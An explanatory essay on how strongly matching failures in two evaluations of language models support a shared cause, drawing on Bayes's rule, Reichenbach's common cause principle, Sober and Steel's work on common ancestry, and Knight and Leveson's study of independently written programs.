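# When Two Evaluations Find the Same AI Failures: How Strong Is the Evidence for a Shared Cause?

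## What two evaluations can agree on, and what a shared cause would be

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text, such as answers, code, and instructions to other software. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) defines an evaluation as a set of tasks presented to a model. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. When two groups of researchers evaluate models in different ways and report much the same failures, a reader may conclude that both sets of failures have one cause, such as a gap in the training data or a habit instilled by a training method. That inference can be sound, but its strength depends on exactly what the two evaluations agree about and what else could have made them agree.

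### Kinds of evaluation

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines four useful terms. A task is one test item with a defined input and a standard of success. A trial is one attempt at a task, and evaluators usually run several because a model's output varies between runs. A grader is the logic that scores the result. A transcript is the full record of a trial, including the model's intermediate steps and its calls to other software.

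In a multiple-choice test, the model picks a letter and a program checks it against the key. This grading is easy and exact, but the evaluator often keeps only the letter. Open-ended questions have many acceptable answers, so they need a person to grade them, or a judge model, meaning a language model that grades or classifies another model's output. In agent tasks, the model works in a loop, running code or changing files, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Here the evaluator tests the model together with the software that drives it. User reports aren't tests. Anthropic describes such feedback as "sparse and self-selected" and skewed towards severe problems, and notes that users rarely explain why something failed.

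A multiple-choice study and a study of agent transcripts therefore record very different kinds of things. One has to specify what matched between them before asking what caused the match.

### Levels of agreement

The crudest thing two studies can agree on is an overall failure rate. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) points out that an accuracy of 75% doesn't show how the other 25% of cases went wrong. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) gives an example, comparing models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. On maths problems, 398 of 450 Qwen runs contained an answer, compared with 293 of 300 DeepSeek runs. A fair number of the Qwen failures were therefore missing answers, which a plain accuracy score counts the same as wrong ones.

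A failure pattern gives more detail than a failure rate. It can describe which tasks a model fails, which wrong answers it gives, or how its failures divide among named types. Researchers can directly compare which tasks models fail if they use the same tasks. Two models that both miss questions 7, 19 and 40 agree more closely than two that merely have the same score, but they may miss the same questions only because those questions are hard.

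Agreement on the same wrong answer is more specific still. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random picking. Unrelated models could still choose the same wrong option because it looks plausible, so this agreement doesn't establish a common origin.

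Studies with no tasks in common can still agree on named kinds of failure, and claims about matches across different methods tend to rely on these kinds. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to find the first major error in each of roughly 7,000 failed answers, drawn from 83 models and 35 datasets. This produced 17 kinds of error, including logical reasoning errors and incorrect unit conversions.

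Agreement that a kind of failure occurs means less when the kinds are broad. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs of multi-agent systems into 6 broad categories and 26 fine ones. Random samples of 50 runs contained all 6 broad categories, but only the full set contained all 26 fine ones. So if two small studies both find a broad kind of failure, they agree on something that nearly any sample would show. Agreement on which kind is most common is a stricter test, but it still assumes that both sets of graders apply the labels the same way, and they may not.

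Finally, two studies can agree on how failure varies with conditions. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, five of the DeepSeek maths runs had "missing-final termination", which is counted separately from the lack of an available answer. All five cases disappeared when the models had more room for output. In *WorldBench* (2026), a test of agents in several languages, the share of failures in which the agent reached its step limit grows as performance falls, up to 43% for one small model. If failures in two separate studies rise and fall with the same change in conditions, that agreement is less likely to be accidental than agreement on a single number.

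### A real pattern and a single cause

Whether a pattern is real and whether it has one cause are separate questions, though people often confuse them. A pattern is real if it would recur with new tasks, new trials and competent graders, and it has one cause if a single factor produces it.

In March and April 2026 users complained, correctly, that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three unrelated changes. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. On March 26 it released a bug that, once a session had been idle for an hour, discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn, which made the model seem forgetful. On April 16 it added an instruction to keep replies short, which hurt the quality of the code. Each change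 affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like one broad, uneven decline. The company's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, but this mismatch with the users' complaints did not show that the decline was unreal.

Something similar had happened the year before. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes a wave of complaints from August and September 2025 to three overlapping faults in the company's servers and their software: misrouted requests, corrupted output, and a compiler bug. In both episodes, Anthropic could separate the causes because it knew what it had changed and when. An outsider counting complaints could have established that something was wrong, but little more.

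The same kind of failure can also have different causes within one model. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough*, point out that when a model fails on a piece of knowledge, the knowledge may be absent, present but hard to recall, or easy to recall but ineffective in use. They retrained a model and found that, in 57.1% of the items where it still failed to apply what it had been taught, its results on recognition and recall tests had changed, so the underlying problem was different even though the visible failure was the same.

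Conversely, different failures can have similar causes. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) covers failures that users reported in three families of open models, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. The symptoms differed between families, but most of the causes fell into the same two classes, faults in the surrounding infrastructure and users' setup mistakes. Together these account for 58% of failures in DeepSeek, 73% in Qwen and 74% in Llama. But setup mistakes are a class of causes rather than a single cause, since users can misconfigure a model in many ways. A shared cause, in the strict sense, is one factor that produces the failures seen in both studies, and unless stated otherwise it means a factor in the models or their training.

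### One model or two

If both studies tested the same model, attributing the failures to "something in the model" explains almost nothing, because the studies share the whole model. More useful questions are whether the failure appears under both methods, and whether one weakness or several produce it. Studies of the same model may also have run it with different settings. Claude Code's default setting, for example, changed on March 4 while the model stayed the same.

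A single model's failures don't necessarily occur together either. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether a model tends to get particular questions right or wrong together, as it should if they depend on the same missing knowledge. When one model's answers were drawn independently, Ali detected no such tendency. It appeared when all the questions in one pass over the test shared a random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt, so it came from how the test was run.

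When the two evaluations test different models, a shared cause has to be something that affected both, such as overlapping training data, a common ancestor model, or a similar training method. Matching failures are more surprising in this case, so there is more to explain. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, agree more in their errors. A Llama model that handles images and a related text-only model gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, which is about what one would expect from closely related models.

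### Five explanations of a match

Whatever the level of agreement, there are five broad ways for it to come about.

1. Chance. Each study's failures have their own origin and happen to match. This is the hypothesis of separate causes.
2. Hard tasks. Some tasks defeat most systems, so models with nothing relevant in common fail them together.
3. The evaluation. The match is an artefact, a product of the way of measuring. Both teams may have used the same ambiguous question, the same faulty grader or the same slanted definition of a category. One Claude model scored 42% on a test called CORE-Bench and 95% after Anthropic fixed the grading and other bugs and loosened the software around the model. Two teams using the uncorrected version would have agreed nicely.
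4. Selective noticing. Many studies come out, and somebody remembers the two that resemble each other. This is a selection effect: some cases are likelier than others to reach a reader.
5. A cause in the models. It might lie in the training data, in lineage (one model descends from another, or both from a third) or in the training method.

Hard tasks and faulty graders are common factors too, in the ordinary sense, but they need different fixes from a cause in the models, since retraining a model won't repair a bad grader. The explanations can also combine. A weakness in the models may be real while a loose category definition makes it look twice as common as it is. Selective noticing can accompany any of the other explanations, because it concerns why anyone is looking at this pair of studies.

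### An invented example

In this invented example, Team A gives a model maths questions and collects 12 failures, six of which it labels "drops a stated condition". In one question, parking costs more after the second hour, and the model notes this in its working but calculates the total at a single rate. Team B reads transcripts of agents at work and collects 10 failures, five of them of the same kind. In one transcript, a customer asks for a refund on only the unopened item of two, and the agent refunds both. Both teams sort their failures into the same six categories.

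Half of the failures in each study are dropped conditions. The studies agree only on the most common kind of failure and its share of the total. They have no tasks in common and no answer options to compare. We can't compare their failure rates, because we don't know how many trials produced the 12 failures in one study and the 10 in the other. It also matters whether the teams tested the same model, and we can't tell that from these numbers.

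Dropped conditions also occur outside the example. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, set out to measure a very similar failure, in which a model's working mentions a required part of a maths problem but a later step drops or misapplies it. In the list that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues drew up, "Missing Required Element" is the second most common of the 17 kinds, and the examples they read were mostly answers that skipped part of the question or ignored a constraint. This bears on the base rate, meaning how often a given failure turns up in studies or models generally, whatever its cause. The higher the base rate, the less remarkable it is that two teams both found the same failure.

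### Putting numbers on it

Bayes's rule, the standard way to combine such considerations, uses odds and conditional probabilities. Odds are a probability written as a ratio, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another, written $P(M \mid S)$ for "the probability of M given S". For example, the 60% that Kim and colleagues report is an estimate of the probability that two models give the same wrong answer, given that both are wrong.

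Let $S$ be the hypothesis that the two teams' failures have a shared cause, and $M$ the observed match, which is that the same category comes top in both studies. Then

$$\frac{P(S \mid M)}{P(\text{not } S \mid M)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(M \mid S)}{P(M \mid \text{not } S)}$$

The odds of a shared cause after seeing the match equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the match if there is a shared cause, divided by its probability if there is not.

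Suppose the odds of a shared cause were 1:4 beforehand, and that a shared cause would put the same category on top in both studies 80% of the time. Suppose also that the only alternative is chance, with all six categories equally likely to come top. Two unrelated studies would then have the same top category one time in six. (The chance that both would have dropped conditions on top is one in 36, but a match on any of the six categories would have counted.) The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ (1/6) = 4.8, which raises the odds from 1:4 to 1.2:1, a probability of about 55%.

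Now suppose the teams' data are the same, but dropped conditions are a common failure everywhere, ranking first in six studies out of ten regardless of cause. Two unrelated studies would both have them first 36% of the time, and would agree on one of the other five categories about 3% of the time, so the chance of a match without a shared cause is roughly 0.4. The likelihood ratio falls to 2, the odds of a shared cause are 1 to 2, and the probability is 33%.

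A high base rate also needs an explanation, which could be a cause common to nearly every model. In that case, the match between Team A and Team B adds little evidence beyond the base rate itself. The 0.4 figure still favors the shared-cause explanation, because it leaves out the effects of the graders, the difficulty of the tasks and how someone came to notice the two studies. Each of those could make a match more likely without a shared cause, which would move the likelihood ratio closer to 1, where the match is no evidence either way.

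## When a match between two failures favours a shared cause

The odds calculation for the two teams needed the probability of the match with and without a shared cause. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about when and by how much a shared cause makes a match more likely. Their examples come mostly from weather, illness and biology, but the reasoning applies to language models with few changes.

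### Reichenbach's principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach set out the principle of the common cause in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, three years after his death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), it concerns two kinds of event, $A$ and $B$, that occur together more often than independent events would:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) > P(A)\,P(B)$$

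Such events are positively correlated. Reichenbach held that in every such case $A$ causes $B$, or $B$ causes $A$, or some earlier event $C$ causes both. A common cause $C$ has to meet four conditions:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \mid C) = P(A \mid C)\,P(B \mid C)$$
$$P(A \text{ and } B \mid \text{not } C) = P(A \mid \text{not } C)\,P(B \mid \text{not } C)$$
$$P(A \mid C) > P(A \mid \text{not } C)$$
$$P(B \mid C) > P(B \mid \text{not } C)$$

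The two equations express screening off, which means that once we know whether $C$ happened, learning whether $A$ happened does not change the probability of $B$. The two inequalities mean that $C$ makes each effect more probable.

Reichenbach's example is a travelling theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights, because they eat at the same restaurants. In the encyclopedia's version, the food is bad on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill 80% of the time after bad food and 10% of the time otherwise. Each is therefore ill on 17% of nights. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with the 2.9% expected if the illnesses were independent. The illnesses are independent within bad-food nights and within good-food nights, and are correlated only when the two kinds of night are combined.

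The philosopher Elliott Sober and the mathematician Mike Steel prove a general form of this result. For a cause that is either present or absent, the equation in Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, reduces to

$$P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A)P(B) = P(C)\,P(\text{not } C)\,\Delta_A\,\Delta_B$$

where $\Delta_A$ is the amount by which $C$ raises the probability of $A$, and $\Delta_B$ the same for $B$. In the theatre example this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0441, exactly the gap between 7.3% and 2.89%.

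If $C$ is always present, $P(\text{not } C)$ is zero and the correlation disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* makes this point about atoms, which are always present and so can't produce a correlation in this sense. Similarly, a habit that every language model picks up from human writing could make a failure very common, but it couldn't explain why two particular models share the failure more often than other pairs do.

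Two failures may also have more than one common cause. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the principle gives the example of two unrelated commuters who both tend to skip the 8 a.m. train if it is full or has no dining car. Knowing that the train is full doesn't make their choices independent, because the dining car still affects both. Likewise, if two models share some training data and a grader, their measured failures may remain correlated after an evaluator has allowed for the data.

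### From coincidence to common cause

Reichenbach also put the principle more loosely: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause" (quoted in San Pedro, *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, 2010). The same argument can be applied to two evaluations.

1. Both studies found a certain failure.
2. If the two findings were independent, it would be improbable for both to occur.
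3. Neither finding caused the other.
4. When an improbable coincidence occurs and neither event caused the other, the events have a common cause.
5. So the two findings have a common cause.

Step 2 is false if the failure has a high base rate. Step 3 may also be false, because Team B may have read Team A's report before choosing its categories, or a developer may have trained one model on the other's output.

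The general claim in step 4 is too strong, even when the coincidence is improbable and there is no direct link. In the theatre example, when both actors are ill, the probability that the food was bad is 0.064 ÷ 0.073, or about 88%. On the other 12% of such nights, they fell ill separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the principle supports inferring a general kind of cause from a correlation, but doesn't establish what happened on one occasion. Two studies that both report dropped conditions count as one occasion. Establishing a correlation would take many pairs of studies, or many tasks that both models attempted.

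Resemblance and correlation are different kinds of evidence for a shared cause. Biologists infer a shared ancestor from the similar bones in human hands, bat wings and whale fins. They aren't applying Reichenbach's principle, which concerns correlations, because nobody has measured how often the traits occur together. Things can also be correlated without being alike. Latin words with "du" tend to have Armenian counterparts with "erk", as in "duo" and "erku", which both mean two. This regularity is evidence that the languages share an ancestor, although the sounds are quite different. Similarly, if one model invented file names on exactly the tasks where another stopped early, their failures would be correlated, but a study that compared only the names of the failures would miss it.

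### Sea levels and bread prices

A real correlation in the data may still have no common cause behind it. Sober (2001), in *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices*, argues that two unrelated quantities will be correlated if both rise steadily over time. San Pedro reproduces his illustrative figures:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venetian sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
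| British bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

In Sober's example, the sea level and the price of bread are both above average in years 5 to 8, which is half the time. If they were independent, both would be above average only a quarter of the time. Sober attributes the match to each quantity rising for its own reasons. Yule (1926) had already described such "nonsense-correlations" between quantities that vary with time, which pass the ordinary test of significance but have no physical meaning.

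Several philosophers have tried to defend Reichenbach's principle. Kevin Hoover's reply, as San Pedro reports it, is that the table shows only an association in a sample, whereas the principle is about probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains the difference with an urn. If we draw balls independently, the share of black balls drawn estimates the share in the urn. Sea levels in successive years are not independent draws, since a high year usually follows another high year, so the frequencies in the table don't estimate any fixed probability. But the encyclopedia also points out that an actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow, so excluding all such cases may mean excluding the theatre company too.

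San Pedro thinks the correlation may well be genuine and offers two other replies. One is to find a factor that screens it off, which is easy. Both quantities are certain to be above average in the later half of the period, so the correlation vanishes once we know that a year falls in that half. But San Pedro admits that he can't see how "being a later year" could be a cause. His other reply is that the correlation needs no causal explanation, because two rising series are bound to have their high values together and the coincidence was never improbable. That seems the better reply, although we would then have to decide which correlations are improbable before we could use the principle.

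Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems with attempts to explain the counterexample away and with attempts to show that it has no practical consequences. He restates the principle as a fallible rule for reasoning from evidence. A fallible rule is enough for judging evaluations, because the reader needs to know how far to trust the inference and can leave open whether every correlation has a cause.

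Differences in task length can make two models' failures coincide more often than independent failures would, even if nothing else links them. Suppose half of Team A's maths questions and half of Team B's agent tasks are short, and the rest are long. Each team's model fails 10% of its short tasks and 50% of its long ones, or 30% overall. If we pair each maths question at random with an agent task of the same length, independent failures would coincide in 9% of pairs. Instead, they coincide in 13%, the average of 1% for short pairs and 25% for long ones.

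This calculation doesn't depend on why the models fail. The maths model may make arithmetic errors while the agent loses track of its files. Longer tasks have more steps at which either model can fail. With a 2% chance of a fatal error at each step, a ten-step task fails 18% of the time and a fifty-step task 64%. Among tasks of the same length, the two models' failures are independent, so length accounts for any correlation between them.

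Two studies in which failure rises with length will agree whatever the causes, because nearly any system would show that trend. Their agreement is therefore little evidence of a shared weakness. A shared trend would be stronger evidence if it involved a condition that most models handle well. For example, length would not explain why failures in both studies rose when dates put the day before the month.

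### How much a match is worth

Sober thinks the kernel of truth in the common cause principle lies in comparing likelihoods. He and Steel use the philosopher Ian Hacking's law of likelihood, according to which an observation favours one hypothesis over another if and only if it is more probable under the first. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly. A shared cause doesn't automatically gain further support from seeming simpler than two separate causes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that a preference for common causes, when plausible, usually rests on empirical assumptions.

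Sober and Steel identify five such assumptions for two species that share a trait. They compare the hypothesis that the species have a common ancestor, which either had the trait or lacked it, with the hypothesis that each species has a separate ancestor. When the argument is applied to language models, the species are models, the trait is a failure, and the common ancestor is shared training data or a shared base model.

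1. Cross-model homogeneity: a species has the same probability of having the trait whether its ancestor was shared or separate.
2. Screening off: given the state of the common ancestor, the two species' traits are independent. With separate ancestors, each species' trait depends only on its own ancestor.
3. Non-extreme probabilities: none of the probabilities involved is exactly 0 or 1.
4. Ancestor independence: if the ancestors are separate, the state of one tells us nothing about the state of the other.
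5. Cross-branch homogeneity: an ancestor with the trait makes the trait more probable in both species, or less probable in both.

Given these assumptions, a shared trait always favours common ancestry, at least slightly. This follows from the equation in the theatre example. If the ancestor shifts both species' probabilities of having the trait in the same direction, the product $\Delta_A\Delta_B$ is positive, and the two species share the trait more often than they would under separate ancestry.

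Sober and Steel point out that the assumptions are not true by logic alone, though standard models of the evolution of two-valued traits satisfy them. The assumptions may not hold for language models. For instance, ancestor independence would fail if two companies collected their data separately but from much the same websites, because the websites would be an earlier shared cause.

The size of the effect takes only a little more algebra. Let $p$ be the base rate of the failure, let $A$ and $B$ mean that the first and second models show it, and let $S$ be the shared-cause hypothesis. By the definition of conditional probability,

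$$P(A \text{ and } B \mid S) = P(A \mid B, S)\,P(B \mid S)$$

Without a shared cause the failures are independent, so the probability of both is $P(A)\,P(B)$. Assume that each model shows the failure with probability $p$, whichever hypothesis is true. Then

$$\frac{P(A \text{ and } B \mid S)}{P(A \text{ and } B \mid \text{not } S)} = \frac{P(A \mid B, S) \times p}{p \times p} = \frac{P(A \mid B, S)}{p}$$

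If the models separated from their common ancestor very recently, a failure in one makes the same failure in the other almost certain. The numerator is then about 1, and the likelihood ratio is close to $1/p$, which is its maximum under these assumptions because no probability exceeds 1.

For more distant ancestors the ratio is smaller. In the simplest model that Sober and Steel use, it is

$$1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\,e^{-2rt}$$

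where $t$ is the time since the split and $r$ is the rate at which traits change. The exponential term is the probability that neither line has undergone a change since then. For a failure with a base rate of 2%, the ratio is 50 immediately after the split, 25.5 when that term has fallen to a half, and 5.9 when it has fallen to a tenth. For a failure with a base rate of 70%, the ratio starts at only 1.4 and sinks towards 1.

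In the two-team example, dropped conditions came top in both studies. If all six categories are equally likely to come top, $p$ is 1/6 and the match multiplies the odds of a shared cause by at most 6. Odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, then rise to at most 6 to 4, or 60%. If dropped conditions come top in 70% of all studies, the match multiplies the odds by at most 1.4, and the probability rises from 20% to at most about 26%. A closer resemblance between the teams' top categories could not raise this figure, because it already assumes that a shared cause guarantees the match.

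The earlier calculation for a category that tops 60% of studies gave a ratio of 2, which is above the ceiling of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The ratio is higher because it is for a match on any category, so it averages the likely match on the common category with unlikely matches on rare ones. Once we know that the match was on the common category, we should use that information, and the evidence for a shared cause becomes weaker.

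Choosing a hypothesis to fit the result can also exaggerate the evidence. Someone might propose a shared cause that produces dropped conditions in particular. The match is certain under this hypothesis but has a probability of one in 36 by chance, so the likelihood ratio is 36 instead of 6. Before seeing the results, however, there was no more reason to expect a cause of dropped conditions than a cause of any of the other five failures. This hypothesis therefore gets only a sixth of the prior probability of a shared cause, and its probability after the match is again 60%.

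### A match that counts against a shared cause

If a common ancestor tends to make its two descendants differ, a match can be evidence that they had separate ancestors. Sober and Steel describe a case with three possible states, X1, X2 and X3. An ancestor has a 49% chance of being in X1, a 2% chance of X2 and a 49% chance of X3. In the first species' line, natural selection turns X1 into X2 but leaves X3 alone. In the second species' line, it turns X3 into X2 but leaves X1 alone. Both species end up in X2.

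With a common ancestor, both species can hardly end up in X2 unless the ancestor was already there, which has a probability of about 0.02. With separate ancestors, each species reaches X2 with probability 0.51, the first from X1 or X2 and the second from X3 or X2, so the probability that both do is about 0.51², or 0.26. The match therefore favours separate ancestry by about 13 to 1.

Something like this could happen with language models. Imagine that base models (models before their final training) are usually either too terse or too wordy, and that a few already drop conditions. One company trains its models to write less, which improves a wordy base model but makes a terse one so brief that it leaves conditions out. Another company trains its models to write more, which improves a terse base model but makes a wordy one so cluttered that conditions get lost. If both finished models drop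 conditions, they probably didn't start from the same base model. The case is contrived, but companies do train their models differently, so we can't assume that a shared base model will affect every model built from it in the same way.

### Odd mistakes and ordinary ones

The $1/p$ rule explains why a shared odd mistake is better evidence of a shared cause than a shared ordinary one. Charles Darwin similarly called adaptive characters "almost valueless to the systematist" in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Whales and fish have similar bodies because both swim, and swimming would favour that shape in unrelated animals too. A shared trait with no use is better evidence of kinship, because a similar way of life would not explain it.

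The seminar slides *Ockham's Razors*, on Sober's book of the same name, apply Darwin's point to student essays. If two essays misspell the same word in the same way, that is strong evidence of plagiarism, whereas both being written in paragraphs is hardly any evidence.

Copying in an exam is a simple example. If 90% of candidates answer a question correctly, two matching correct answers favour copying by at most 1/0.9, or 1.1 to 1. If two candidates choose the same wrong answer, and only 2% of all candidates choose it, the ratio may be as high as 50 to 1. Five such shared correct answers give a combined ratio of at most 1.7 to 1, while two such shared wrong answers could give 2,500 to 1.

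The last figure assumes that each odd answer is separate evidence. Two candidates who misunderstood the same formula may make several odd mistakes because of it, and multiplying the ratios would count that one misunderstanding several times. If they learned the formula from the same bad textbook, their mistakes have a shared cause even if neither copied. The match is evidence for a shared cause in general, and an investigator needs other evidence, such as a seating plan, to tell copying from a bad textbook.

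Odd mistakes that only one candidate made are evidence against copying. Suppose copying would reproduce a given odd mistake half the time. A shared mistake with a base rate of 2% then has a ratio of 25, and each odd mistake that only one candidate made has a ratio of about 0.5. One shared mistake and four unshared ones give a combined ratio of only about 1.7, so an investigator who reported only the shared mistake would greatly overstate the evidence for copying.

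A mistake that looks odd to a person may be ordinary for a language model. Kim and colleagues found that models often give identical wrong answers. The relevant base rate is how often other models make the same mistake on the same question.

Darwin's rule also needs a qualification, because some useful traits are excellent evidence of common ancestry. Nearly all living things use the same genetic code, and biologists regard this as strong evidence that they share an ancestor, even though the code is useful to all of them. Sober and Steel explain this by distinguishing two kinds of natural selection. Directional selection pushes a species towards a trait whatever its ancestor was like, as it did when whales adapted to swimming. This makes a match likely even without common ancestry, so the match is weaker evidence than it would be for a trait that changes at random.

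Stabilising selection preserves existing traits. It can leave the base rate $p$ unchanged while making it more likely that two descendants have both kept their ancestor's trait, which raises $P(A \mid B, S)$. If a trait has a base rate of 10% and there is a 25% chance that neither line has changed since the split, the likelihood ratio is 3.25. If selection halves the rate of change, that chance rises to 50% and the ratio to 5.5.

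Sober and Steel also find that a shared harmful trait, which selection tends to remove, is stronger evidence of common ancestry than a neutral one. Similarly, if a failure that developers try hard to train away survives in two models, it should be less likely that each model acquired it separately. But if both developers reward short answers, their models may independently learn to omit conditions, much as whales and fish independently evolved similar body shapes.

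### Helgeson's objection

Sober thinks Darwin used the argument "similar, therefore descended from a common ancestor" throughout the *Origin*. Helgeson (2016), in *Modus Darwin Reconsidered*, disputes both the history and the mathematics. Darwin's remark about adaptive characters comes from a discussion of classification, where the question is which species are more closely related, and every possible answer assumes a common ancestor. On Helgeson's reading, Darwin was arguing that greater similarity means more recent common ancestry, rather than using similarity to show that a common ancestor existed.

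Helgeson's mathematical objection is that traits that vary by degree rarely match exactly, and that without an exact match the result depends on choices nobody can justify. Suppose a bone is 1 cm long in one species and 4 cm long in another. If the possible lengths run from 1 to 10 cm, he calculates a likelihood ratio barely above 1. The same observation favours separate ancestry if the range is 1 to 5 cm and common ancestry if it is 1 to 15 cm, and evolutionary theory doesn't supply the right range.

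The answer also depends on how much the species have changed since they separated. Very soon after separating, two species with a common ancestor should still be almost identical, so even a small difference favours separate ancestry. After a longer time, the same difference may favour common ancestry. Darwin's contemporaries could hardly have judged which case applied, because respectable estimates of the age of geological eras differed by more than a factor of 100.

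The historical objection doesn't affect the $1/p$ rule, whose validity doesn't depend on what Darwin meant. Helgeson grants that Darwin may have argued from similarity in one place, near the end of the *Origin*, where he cites how much all living things have in common to suggest that all life began with one form. Darwin warned there that analogy could mislead.

The mathematical objection is more serious, but it doesn't overturn the result for exact matches. Under the five assumptions, an exact match favours common ancestry however much time has passed, although the strength of the evidence varies. Named categories of failure produce exact matches, since either both teams put dropped conditions first or they don't. But a version of Helgeson's problem still arises, because someone has to decide how many categories there are. With six equally likely categories, the likelihood ratio can be at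 most 6. Splitting the same failures into 26 equally likely categories raises that limit to 26, even though the models' behaviour hasn't changed.

The remedy is to measure $p$ instead of deriving it from the number of categories. The slides on Sober's book describe a woman who sees a red sailboat on a lake every day for a week. If a tenth of the lake's boats are red, the probability of seven red sightings is one in ten if she saw the same boat every day, and one in ten million if she saw a different boat each day. Anyone can check the one-tenth figure by counting boats, and it doesn't depend on how many colours a boat could be. For language models, the equivalent is applying the same categories to many other models and counting how often each category comes top. The result still depends on how the categories are worded, but no longer on an arbitrary assumption that they are equally likely.

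As an alternative, Helgeson takes three species that differ from one another by 3, 10 and 13 units on some trait, and asks which two are most closely related. The possible family trees keep the same ranking under a very wide range of assumptions about time, as long as every branch is lengthened or shortened by the same proportion. The ranking can change if one line evolved faster than the others. An evaluator could similarly run a third model through both teams' tests and check whether the original two resemble each other more than either resembles the third. If all three drop conditions equally often, the match between the original two is not evidence of a special connection between them.

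## Why independent systems fail on the same hard tasks

Software engineers worried about shared failures long before anyone compared language models. In the late 1970s, some proposed N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification (the document that sets out what the program must do). All the programs run on each input, and the system adopts the majority's answer. If each program fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two given programs fail together on only one input in a million. The Airbus A310 took a similar approach, using two programs to control its slats and flaps, so the assumption of independence mattered for safety.

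### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, which compared 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine of them, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote the other eighteen. Each program reads radar reflections, checks fifteen conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Most of the conditions are geometric, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius.

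Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1% of them. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

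The published failure counts are enough to work out how many joint failures to expect from independent programs. If program $i$ fails on $f_i$ of the million inputs, programs $i$ and $j$ should fail together on about $f_i f_j / 1{,}000{,}000$ of them. Adding this up over all 351 pairs of programs gives

$$\frac{(\sum f_i)^2 - \sum f_i^2}{2 \times 1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{18{,}962^2 - 104{,}214{,}398}{2{,}000{,}000} \approx 127.7$$

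An input on which three programs fail counts as three pairs, so the expected number of inputs is slightly lower, about 127. The observed number was about ten times that. The standard deviation of such a count (the typical size of its random variation) is about $\sqrt{127}$, or 11.3, so the excess of 1,128 is about 100 standard deviations. Knight and Leveson report 100.51 for this statistic, which they call $z$. They would have rejected independence at any value above 2.33.

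Many joint failures occurred in programs written by students at different universities, so the similar backgrounds of students at the same university can't explain all of them. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.3. But the students could use any reference books they liked, so a shared source could still have led them to the same mistakes.

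### The difficulty function

A year earlier, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had shown that programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers share nothing. The paper treats each program as a random draw from the population of all programs that might be written for a given specification. Let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of that population that fails on input $x$. Later writers call $\theta$ the difficulty function. For language models, $\theta(x)$ is the probability that a model drawn at random from some population fails task $x$.

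The result takes three steps.

1. Fix a task $x$ and draw two systems independently. Each fails with probability $\theta(x)$, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$.
2. Now draw the task at random too. The probability that both fail is the average of $\theta(x)^2$ over all tasks, written $E[\theta^2]$.
3. The variance of $\theta$, a measure of how much difficulty differs between tasks, is by definition $E[\theta^2] - (E[\theta])^2$. Therefore

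$$P(\text{both fail}) = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the product of the two average failure rates, which is how often both systems would fail if their failures were independent. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if all tasks that can come up are equally hard. So if difficulty varies among those tasks, even two systems built in complete isolation will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

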